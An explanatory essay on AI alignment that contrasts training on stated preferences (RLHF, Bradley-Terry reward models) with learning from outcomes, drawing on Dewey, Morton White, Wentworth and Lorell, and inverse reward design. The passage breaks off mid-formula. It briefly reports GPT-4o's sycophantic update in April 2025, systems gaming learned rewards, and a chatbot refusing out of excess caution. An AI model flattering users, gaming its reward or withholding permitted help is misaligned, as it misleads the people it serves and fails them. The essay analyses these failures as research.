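# Learning AI values by treating stated preferences as hypotheses tested against outcomes

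## How AI systems learn from stated preferences

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on what people say they want. Usually somebody reads two answers to the same request and says which is better, and training makes answers like that one more likely. But a person who says "I want this" is normally also predicting that getting it will turn out well, and people often get such predictions wrong. A different approach would treat the statement as a hypothesis about what the person values and revise it based on what happens when somebody acts on it.

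Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. The assistant does exactly what she asked and books a flight that costs $140 less than the direct one but has two connections and a night in an airport. She arrives exhausted, sleeps through the dinner the night before the wedding, and wishes she had paid the extra $140.

Her *stated preference*, what she said she wanted, was the lowest fare. Her *revealed preference*, what her choices suggest she wants, may have been different if, for example, she paid extra to fly direct on her last three trips. The *outcome* is what happened to her after the booking, including the missed dinner and the $140. Her *values* are what she cares about, presumably time with her sister and not wasting money, in some proportion. Nobody can observe her values directly. Her statement, her past choices and the outcome are all evidence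 about them, and here the evidence conflicts.

The outcome could correct either of two mistakes. Perhaps she wanted the right things but wrongly expected to sleep on the plane. Or perhaps she knew she would be exhausted, thought one dinner hardly mattered, and discovered in her hotel room that it did. In that case, her view of what is worth wanting changed. To learn from her regret, an assistant has to know whether her mistake was about overnight flights or about her family.

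*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel illustrates the trouble with instructions with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Revealed preferences come from behaviour that a machine can observe, and economists have long studied them, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour (the woman may have flown direct because her employer was paying). People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. So neither what a person says nor what she does settles what she values. AI developers have mostly worked with what people say.

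### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Lambert describes the InstructGPT recipe as the standard one in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training.

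Some preparation comes first: people write examples of good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the preferences enter.

*Collecting comparisons.* Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 requests in this dataset yielded many comparisons.

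*Fitting a reward model.* The developers take a language model and change its last layer so that it puts out a single number, a score r, for any response. They then adjust it until its scores predict the contractors' choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. During fitting, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

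The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons don't show whether either response was good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best one available, and that sometimes all of the answers are wrong.

The developers then use the reward model to train the system. The system writes responses to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and, with enough training, the system will find responses that score well without being good. They can then collect new comparisons on the improved system and repeat the process.

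The method worked very well by its own measure, which was a comparison between texts. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

### The comparison as the target

This procedure does not depend on what happens after the comparison. In the setup that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the system receives a request and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. In the wedding flight example, a contractor reads two itineraries and picks the cheaper one because the request said "cheapest", and this choice is recorded before anyone boards a plane. The contractor is also not the traveller, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a labeler thinks a user meant may differ from what the user did mean.

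The usual quality checks don't close this gap, because they measure agreement with human judgments. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. These rates are respectable for a messy task, but a mistaken forecast shared by the contractors would raise them as much as a correct one.

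Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They instead asked about features visible in the response itself, such as violent content or whether it denigrated a protected group. This was sensible, since they had little means of finding out how anyone used the responses, but it meant dropping a question whose answer depended on consequences.

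Later methods have mostly changed who or what judges responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a language model compares responses using written principles. Other developers have a model grade each response against a checklist. In both cases the judgment is still based only on the response. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a limited exception. It uses a program to check a result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, but no such program exists for checking whether the traveller should have taken the direct flight.

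OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that replacing contractors' ratings with those of real users isn't enough. The company had updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the training signals. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions develop over time. The raters were the right people, but they gave their ratings too early, or at least the company relied too much on early ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in its feedback.

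### Alignment as preference satisfaction

The idea that comparisons might be enough comes largely from economics. Rational choice theory models a person as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of how much the person would like each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if someone's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function represents them. This leads easily to the view that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the wider cluster of views "preferentist". These views include the claims that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents in general maximize expected utility,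 and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

In a common model of imperfectly rational choice, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF, with expected utility in place of the score r.

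The forecast is part of the term E. Suppose a traveller values the $140 at 3 units and the dinner at 10, and believes the cheap flight carries a 10% risk of missing the dinner. The cheap flight then comes out ahead by 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2. A second traveller also values the money at 3, but she values the dinner at only 2 and puts the risk at 50%. For her, the cheap flight is ahead by 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. Both will choose it 88% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns the same gap for both. If the true risk is 50%, the first traveller would favour the direct flight by 2 if she knew, while the second would change nothing. An assistant cannot work out which traveller it is serving from comparisons between these two tickets, however many it sees.

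Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that people construct preferences, often on the spot, from reasons and values such as honesty or health. A preference alone records which option a person favored but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new situation. Sometimes the reasons don't yield a ranking. Their example is a choice between living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, which a single score cannot represent. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, or adapt to their circumstances.

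Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the usual description of RLHF is wrong. In their view, contractors who compare two responses are judging how well each does a particular job, such as following instructions, rather than reporting what they want for their own lives. Their preferences are therefore data about what counts as doing that job well. The researchers propose aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respect for the user's values, and having everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards for it.

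This seems right about what the contractors are doing, but it doesn't resolve the flight example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings where people readily trade one consideration off against another, such as travel planning. The traveller had no trouble weighing money against comfort. If she was the first of the two, she just had the facts wrong, and a contractor applying the standard of a good assistant to the same itineraries could easily get them wrong too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss systems that would aim for what a person would prefer if better informed. Gabriel considers the same idea and notes that somebody would have to apply a corrective filter to people's actual preferences. Better information also wouldn't correct a well-informed wish to hurt someone.

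In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on aligning AI with human values against a list of questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 90% treated values as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximization. Lambert observes that "value" in reinforcement learning also means a numerical estimate of future reward, which probably adds to the ambiguity.

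The sample is biased toward this result. Smart and colleagues drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four well-known works, including *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which are mostly about learning from human comparisons. Papers that cite these works will tend to use preferences, and Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximization is unsurprising given how RLHF works. The sampling explains the missing definitions less well, since authors who use RLHF can still define what a value is. Annotators agreed on that question about 75% of the time. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether papers treat values as static, so the finding that 53% do deserves little weight.

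### The case for taking people at their word

Developers have good reasons to work this way, the most serious being that the user should have the authority to decide. It is the traveller's money and her sister, so if she says she wants the cheapest flight, an assistant that books a more expensive one because it has inferred her deeper values has overruled her. The assistant might be right, but it might also be wrong, or serve a company that earns a commission on more expensive tickets, and she would have a hard time telling the difference. Anyone proposing a method that looks behind what people say has to answer this charge of paternalism.

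Stated preferences are relatively easy to collect. Judging two answers is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert gives this as one of the main reasons the method works. He still estimates that human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Following up on outcomes would mean waiting for the consequences and finding the person again for every data point, and some consequences take years.

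Stated preferences can also be checked. A second contractor can read the same two responses, and the traveller can see whether her ticket was the cheapest. A claim about what she really wanted can't be checked this way when she books. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question about potential harm largely for this reason, because people were guessing.

These reasons count against ignoring what people say or replacing it with somebody else's theory of their good, but much less against learning from what happened afterwards. The traveller's authority over her life doesn't depend on predicting correctly how she will feel about waiting on an airport bench, and the wish that she had flown direct is her own. An assistant could still treat her words as strong evidence and book what she asks for, while using the result to help interpret her next request. The American philosopher John Dewey similarly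 thought that experience could test value judgments in general, much as it tests other predictions.

An AI system would do this in four steps. It would *infer* several value hypotheses (provisional claims about what she cares about) from her request and give each a probability. For example, she might be short of money, or she might just have assumed the flights were much alike. It would *observe* the outcome or get a report of it from her. It would *attribute* the bad result to a cause, such as a poor forecast, a mistaken view of what mattered, or only a delayed plane. Then it would *revise* only the hypotheses that the result bears on, so that the next time she asks for the cheapest flight to a family occasion, it mentions the night on the bench before she pays.

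## Value judgments as predictions that experience can correct

John Dewey (1859–1952) held that anyone who judges a thing to be good is making a prediction, and that people test the prediction by acting on it, much as a chemist tests a hypothesis by running the reaction. He developed this view in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*. If he was right, sensible people revise their own value judgments in this way, and an assistant that revises its view of a user after a trip goes badly is doing the same on her behalf.

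### Liking something and judging it good

Dewey separated *valuing* (or prizing) from *evaluation* (or appraising). Valuing is liking or disliking, and for him it consists mostly of behaviour, such as a baby turning toward a voice or a diner picking up a fork without thinking about it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is valuing it, and if she says "I like ice cream" she is reporting that she values it. Neither remark is a value judgment. Evaluation starts when someone asks whether to keep wanting the thing.

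In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey distinguishes reports from predictions using pairs of words such as desired and desirable, or satisfying and satisfactory. "That thing has been eaten" reports an event, while "That thing is edible" requires some knowledge of what the thing will do inside a body. Similarly, calling something satisfying reports how it feels now, while calling it satisfactory predicts that it "will do", meaning that it will go on serving its purpose. *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) reads Dewey as holding that nothing is desirable unless somebody desires it, but that many things people desire are not desirable.

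*The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) quotes Dewey's remark that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter". When habit stops working, a person imagines some courses of action and settles on one. Dewey called what she settles on an *end-in-view*. She adopts it to get past the difficulty, so it is closer to a plan than to a craving. *Dewey’s moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) gives the example of a mariner who sees a storm ahead and has a choice of ports. One is very safe but would delay the voyage a lot and cost him money. Another is less safe but quicker. His home port would also cost him money, but his crew could see their families. The port he chooses is his end for the moment, but it is also a means of continuing the voyage, so he can compare the ports by what each would lead to.

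On this theory, a value judgment is a prediction that if a person acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow and she would value them. It combines a claim about cause and effect with a claim about how she will respond. The traveller might judge, "If I take the cheapest flight, I'll save $140 and arrive a bit tired, and I'll be glad I did it." She could be wrong about the consequences or about what is worth wanting. If she regrets the choice, her regret alone shows that the judgment was wrong, but not which claim was false.

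Acting on a value judgment produces the evidence for testing it. Anderson's rough version of a value judgment is "try it, you'll like it", which experience can refute. Dewey applied the idea to moral principles too. He compared a moral law to a law in physics, a formula for how to respond when specified conditions hold, and he thought people should be ashamed to defend one out of loyalty. He considered even a well-confirmed value judgment provisional, because circumstances change and because people don't know the consequences of things they never tried. The second reason limits what can be learned from outcomes. For example, a traveller who always flies direct never finds out whether she would have minded an overnight layover.

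### The ice cream case

Anderson illustrates the theory with a person who cannot digest lactose. She eats ice cream out of habit, gets stomach aches, and discovers that the ice cream causes them. Knowing the cause doesn't settle what she should do. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or look for a lactose-free kind. She thinks through how each would go, including whether the pills have side effects and whether the substitute tastes good. She concludes that lactose-free ice cream is best, because the pills are a bother and the substitute tastes just as good. If she finds the substitute chalky after a week of eating it, her judgment was wrong and she has a reason to reconsider the pills.

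Anderson thinks the person's end changed here, as well as her means. The person used to go for ice cream without thinking, and now she goes for a particular kind for reasons she could explain. She also wants ordinary ice cream less, because she has come to see it as the cause of her stomach aches. One could object that she wanted dessert without pain all along, so only the means changed. She hardly had that aim in mind before the first ache, but the objection still has some force in this example, because one can redescribe almost any change of ends as a change of means to some vaguer end.

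Two of Anderson's other examples are harder to explain this way. In one, a person walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. In the other, a man who usually cares more about durability and price than style needs a suit for interviews that could get him a much better paid job. His habits don't settle how much style should count, partly because the job would change both his income and his tastes. He has to decide how to weigh these qualities while looking at actual suits and thinking about what each would be for. An assistant that had learned his weights from ten years of receipts might well choose the wrong suit.

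The lactose-intolerant person has to hold something fixed while he deliberates, so he never asks whether a stomach ache is bad. Dewey accepted that judgment eventually reaches what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". Dewey thought people could appraise any such prizing at some other time, but not all of them at once. This is a plausible account of how people change their minds, but it means that an outcome can test a preference only against other things the person cares about and isn't questioning at the time.

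Eames argues that Dewey never made clear how a felt liking turns into a judgment. In some places Dewey wrote that enjoyment passes "insensibly" into appraisal, and in others that a shock or a felt difficulty triggers it. In 1949 he said the two differ in emphasis, not in kind, and admitted he had earlier separated them too sharply. Testing a value judgment against experience depends on how liking and judgment are related. If disappointment with a chalky dessert is a feeling with no content, it is hard to see how it could contradict a judgment, but if it is already a judgment, the test only checks one judgment against another.

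Welchman's account of Dewey suggests a solution. She writes that he regarded sensations as bodily events, like breathing or digesting, which mean something to a person only once she interprets them as signs. For much the same reason, he rejected the idea that people simply get their values from their passions. On this reading, disappointment is evidence that a person can misread, like other evidence.

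### White's objection

In 1949 the American philosopher Morton White criticized Dewey in "Value and Obligation in Dewey and Lewis". Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, argues that White's objection was that Dewey could not define moral judgments in empirical terms and still have them express obligations. On this reading, the objection is more specific than the charge that Dewey crudely tried to derive an "ought" from an "is", such as what people ought to desire from what they do desire. Dewey had left himself open to it by writing that a judgment about what is to be desired has a *de jure* quality and makes a claim on future action.

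His comparison with "edible" shows the problem, because facts about digestion determine whether a mushroom is edible but don't oblige anyone to eat it. Similarly, if a man would still want something after learning all about its causes and consequences, that is just another fact about him. If he still wants to humiliate a rival, it would be very odd to conclude that he ought to.

White thought that C. I. Lewis, another pragmatist, had done somewhat better. Sánchez García (2017) explains in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory* that Lewis treated statements about value as empirical but held that empirical facts alone can never determine what is right. White didn't think this solved the problem either. Lewis recognised only two kinds of knowledge, empirical and analytic (true because of what the words mean), so White thought Lewis had to say that ethical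 truths were either true by definition or not knowledge at all. Sánchez García thinks White misread Lewis here. White returned to the debate in *Desire and Desirability* (1996), a rejoinder to a reply by Dewey that was published after Dewey's death.

Dewey has several replies, some better than others. Sinclair defends the reply that White was wrong to look for moral obligations in judgments about what to do, which Dewey meant only as fallible directives for dealing with somebody's problem. This seems right for the ice cream case. The woman has a stomach ache and wants it to stop, so she needs conditional advice about which kind to buy, not a duty to buy the lactose-free kind.

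Sinclair also thinks White assumed a logical separation between describing and prescribing that Dewey's account of inquiry rules out. As Dewey points out in *The Construction of Good*, scientists constantly judge that an observation is worth making or a hypothesis worth entertaining, so science depends on norms too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks value judgments are uniquely suspect. But it doesn't help anyone choose between norms, because the man who wants to humiliate his rival could agree with all of it.

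To deal with him, Dewey has to bring in other people or the man's own character. Anderson explains that, for Dewey, people can rightly condemn someone who laughs at the victims of a natural disaster, even if the laughter doesn't add to their suffering, because it strengthens a trait that tends toward cruelty. Dewey thought people should ask, before endorsing a desire, whether they could approve of someone who had it. By the 1930s, according to Welchman, he had concluded that the good, the right and the virtuous are independent and can't be reduced to one another. On this view, obligations come from the claims people make on one another within shared practices, such as raising children.

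This last reply is probably his best, but it requires accepting much of what White argued. The "ought" now comes from other people's claims, and testing one's own desires would not have produced it. It is also conditional, because on Welchman's account a person can refuse to take part in a practice.

Dewey's method can correct a user's plans by checking them against the other things she cares about, which is most of what an assistant needs to do when booking flights. The method doesn't by itself show that she ought to care about the passenger in the next seat. An assistant could collect excellent data on how that passenger's trip went, but the data would be irrelevant to judging her plans until someone decided that the passenger's interests matter.

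### Reactions as evidence about one's own values

In a more recent account, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) keep the idea of testing and apply it to people's beliefs about their own values. They start from the way people talk. Someone thought she wanted a thing, tried it, and found it "pretty meh". Someone else pursued a goal for years and now thinks it was only a social script. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks at face value and accept that these people had beliefs about their own values that turned out to be wrong. They contrast this with a program trained by reward, which may change its behaviour without having any beliefs about what it values.

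They use "values" to mean a structure in a person's mind. Her stated preferences, choices and momentary pleasures are useful but only proxies for that structure. They say the evidence about it comes from reward, meaning the body's own signals of enjoyment or disgust. Reward is evidence about what she values, not the thing she values, and she uses it to update her beliefs about her values just as she uses what she sees to update her beliefs about the weather.

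Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. The eater enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he pictures himself eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Then he hears that they are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate, this time without feeling anything in particular. Finally he reflects on the disgust. He knows that he recoils automatically from putting insects in his mouth and would do so whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the downgrade, although he may still feel a bit queasy.

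Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. When either of two causes could have produced the evidence, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. A wet street suggests rain, but less strongly once you see a street-cleaning truck. The same reasoning helps in interpreting outcomes. If the traveller says an hour after landing that she hates the cheap flight, lack of sleep could explain it, but it is a much worse explanation if she says the same thing two weeks later.

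It is hard to decide which causes of a person's reactions to separate from their values. The eater treats his aversion to insects as hardcoded and discounts it because, on reflection, he doesn't endorse it. But a taste for rich food is presumably hardcoded too, so by the same reasoning he could discount the pleasure he started from. He chooses between the two reactions by asking which he endorses, and endorsement is the kind of value judgment he was trying to test. People manage this well enough in their own lives. It is more worrying when an assistant makes the choice for someone else, because it could explain away any complaint by saying that she was tired or hungry, or that she would see the sense of it later.

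The account also does not quite do what its title says it does. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, reward is evidence of what a person values, which is a fact about her. White was asking what she ought to value, and they do not answer that question.

### When there was no preference to find

In a footnote, Wentworth and Lorell mention that a confused person can have beliefs about something that doesn't exist, such as where his dog is when he doesn't own one. There is some evidence that people can likewise have beliefs about preferences they don't have.

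In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet offered a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a larger one. People often chose the bet with the likely small win, but when asked to name a price for each bet, many of the same people priced the other one higher. No stable ranking of the bets fits both answers. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing gives more weight to the odds. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to think that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that how the question is asked affects the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the same view in arguing against relying on preferences.

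People construct only some of their preferences on the spot. They already know, for example, that they don't want a stomach ache. The problem is worst when the options are unfamiliar or hard to compare, as may be the case with the wedding flight. The traveller had probably never put a price on dinner with her sister until she had to do so on the booking page.

If there was no fact about how much she cared, Wentworth and Lorell's account has a problem, because her belief about it could not be right or wrong. Dewey's theory works better here. Dostie Proulx (2016), in *Early Forms of Metaethical Constructivism in John Dewey’s Pragmatism*, reads him as an early constructivist. Constructivists hold that a person who judges something valuable is giving it its value, from the standpoint of someone who has to act, rather than detecting a value that was already there or just venting a feeling. Some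 judgments are still better than others, since people judge in light of earlier judgments, many of which they inherit from their community.

Testing still makes sense on this view because the judgment is about the future. "I'll be glad I took the cheap flight" can turn out false the day after the wedding, even if there was no fact about her preference when she booked. Similarly, a pollster can be wrong about an election that most voters haven't thought about yet. The test shows whether her judgment holds up once she has to live with the result; it doesn't uncover a hidden preference.

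But what she says afterwards is also an answer to a question, and she may construct that answer too. She says she regrets the night in the airport, but hesitates when asked whether she would have paid $140 to avoid it. An assistant should therefore trust her verdict more if it stays the same when the question is asked in different ways. If it changes, the assistant may have to accept that she has no settled view, which makes it difficult to use any method that requires a numerical value.

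Acting on a preference can also change the person. Suppose the man with the job interviews buys the expensive suit and loves it a year later. He may have predicted his future taste correctly, or owning the suit may have helped form that taste. His satisfaction looks the same in both cases, and somebody has to decide whether his earlier or his later self is the better judge.

### Principles drawn from observed effects

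Dewey wanted societies as well as individuals to learn this way, and Papyshev (2025) applies the idea to AI governance in *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*. Papyshev objects that RLHF and Constitutional AI start from general ethical principles and work down to cases. He proposes that developers instead study cases in which AI systems failed or caused harm, derive practical principles from them, and adapt those principles as further effects become visible. He draws on Dewey and the other American pragmatists, legal pragmatism, and theories of the public interest.

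He somewhat misdescribes the methods he wants to replace. Constitutional AI's principles guide the judgments used in training, which makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent them, whereas he writes that the principles are built into a system's architecture so that it cannot violate them. RLHF isn't very top-down either, since contractors judge one pair of responses at a time. His complaint about practical impacts is much stronger. A principle based on what happened to people after they used a system would rest on evidence that the contractors' comparisons of texts don't contain.

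In outline, the proposal specifies the evidence (observed failures and harms), the direction of reasoning (from cases to principles), who derives the principles (developers) and the need to keep revising. Papyshev calls the process democratic and says that it would reflect changing public values. The outline leaves open what counts as a harm and who decides when the people affected disagree. It also gives no rule for deriving a principle from a case. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine and she falls ill, for example, developers could reasonably conclude that chatbots should never discuss doses, should always refer people to a pharmacist, or should check their units.

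White's objection also applies here. Developers need a standard of failure before they can classify an incident as one, and a list of incidents won't supply that standard. Dewey could reply that they should start with the standards they have and revise them later, which is reasonable if they actually do so. Relying on recorded failures would also skew what developers learn. The records will include the woman who got the wrong dose, but probably not someone who took the wrong dose after a chatbot that had become too cautious gave no answer.

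## Inferring what a person values from what they say

An assistant that treats a request as evidence has to decide how much the request should change its view of the person. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. The assistant starts with a set of hypotheses about what the person values and gives each a *prior*, its probability before she says anything. It also gives each a *likelihood*, the probability that she would say what she did if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after her statement.

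Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. Either money is tight (30%), or she could afford any of the flights and assumed they were much alike (70%). She would ask for the cheapest flight perhaps 80% of the time if money is tight, and perhaps 40% of the time if she assumed the flights were alike. The posterior probability that money is tight is then (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%. Her request raises the probability of a tight budget from 30% to 46%, but it is still slightly more likely that she hadn't looked at the layovers, so the assistant should probably mention them before it books.

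These numbers are guesses. The likelihoods are the hardest to justify because they are claims about how people talk and choose. Much of the research is about where to get these likelihoods.

### How much a choice reveals

Inferring what a person values from what they say usually relies on the model of imperfect choice that also underlies RLHF, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

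Suppose the assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to prefer the cheap flight by 2 units or the direct one by 2 units, and she then picks the cheap one. If β is 0.5, the probability that she prefers the cheap flight rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 1, it rises to 88%, and if β is 3, it rises to 99.8%. How strongly her choice supports that preference therefore depends on β, which the assistant had to assume. The assistant can't work out β from her choices alone, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged.

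### Inverse reward design

The idea of treating a stated goal as evidence in this way comes from robotics. A designer writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot tries to score well. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat this formula as evidence of what the designer wants, written with a particular setting in mind.

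"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function still gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes that score literally may drive straight into the lava.

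Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce behaviour they like *in the setting where they test them*. The likelihood is:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote down, w\* is the weights that capture what she really wants, and M̃ is the training setting. A path through the map is ξ, and φ(ξ) lists its features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The expectation E is over the paths a robot would take in the training setting if it followed w̃. This is the choice model again, with possible reward functions as the options. A reward function is judged by the behaviour it leads to on the training map, so Alice can be likely to write w̃ even if it looks nothing like w\*.

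Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

where φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that Alice's weights produce. Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Without it, the hypothesis that Alice loves everything would always do well, because it gives any behaviour a high score. Z is expensive to calculate, since each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, either by sampling some reward functions or by pretending that the robot has watched β demonstrations of good driving and inferring Alice's goals from those.

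### The lava example

No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. Changing the true weight on lava changes neither the exponential nor Z. Her reward function therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot's posterior for it is the same as its prior.

Suppose the robot started with two hypotheses about lava, that it is harmless (0 points) and that it is terrible (−10 points), and gave each a probability of 50%. Those probabilities stay at 50%. Crossing the lava would save travel time worth 2 points, so the expected value of crossing is 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3, and the robot goes around. If p is the probability that lava is terrible, the expected value is 2 − 10p, so the robot would cross if p fell below 20%.

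Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule, in which the robot draws a sample of possible weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. If "terrible" is in the sample, crossing is worth 2 − 10 = −8, however improbable "terrible" is. If p were 1%, a robot that maximized expected value would cross, for an expected gain of 1.9, while a worst-case planner with "terrible" in its sample would go round. But a sample of ten would miss a 1% hypothesis about 90% of the time, so the robot's caution depends partly on chance. In their tests, finding the worst case separately for each step worked much better than finding it for the whole path, probably because a single sampled set of weights then doesn't have to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

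A worst-case planner also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold during training.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In another, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because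 it could label lava as the target.

The researchers picked the written weights at random in the simpler versions of these experiments and set them by hand in the harder ones, so nobody actually designed a reward. The results show that the method helps if designers behave as modeled, but they don't show whether designers behave that way.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had participants write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The researchers treated each function as evidence about the same true reward and multiplied the likelihoods. Across a grid-world study and a robot-arm study, writing separate functions took people 51% less time on average than writing one for all the environments. The inferred reward also led to 70% less *regret*, the gap between the score a system achieves and the best available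 score, in environments the participants had not seen. But the researchers showed the 30 participants in the grid-world study a path produced by a hidden reward function and asked them to write a function that would reproduce the path, so these participants weren't expressing their own wishes.

### Choosing what to ask next

Going round the lava is sensible, but asking Alice about it would be better. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns the method into a series of questions. In its example, Alice sets up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalizing only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight, the one she wants. Because the assistant has never wrongly chosen an overnight flight, she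 forgets to penalize them, and it buys one the next time it shops.

Ordinary inverse reward design learns from her final formula only that the $7 flight was the best on that list. The active version has her compare flights she would normally reject. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She chooses the one that leads to the $8 flight, and the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

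To choose a question, the system calculates its *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

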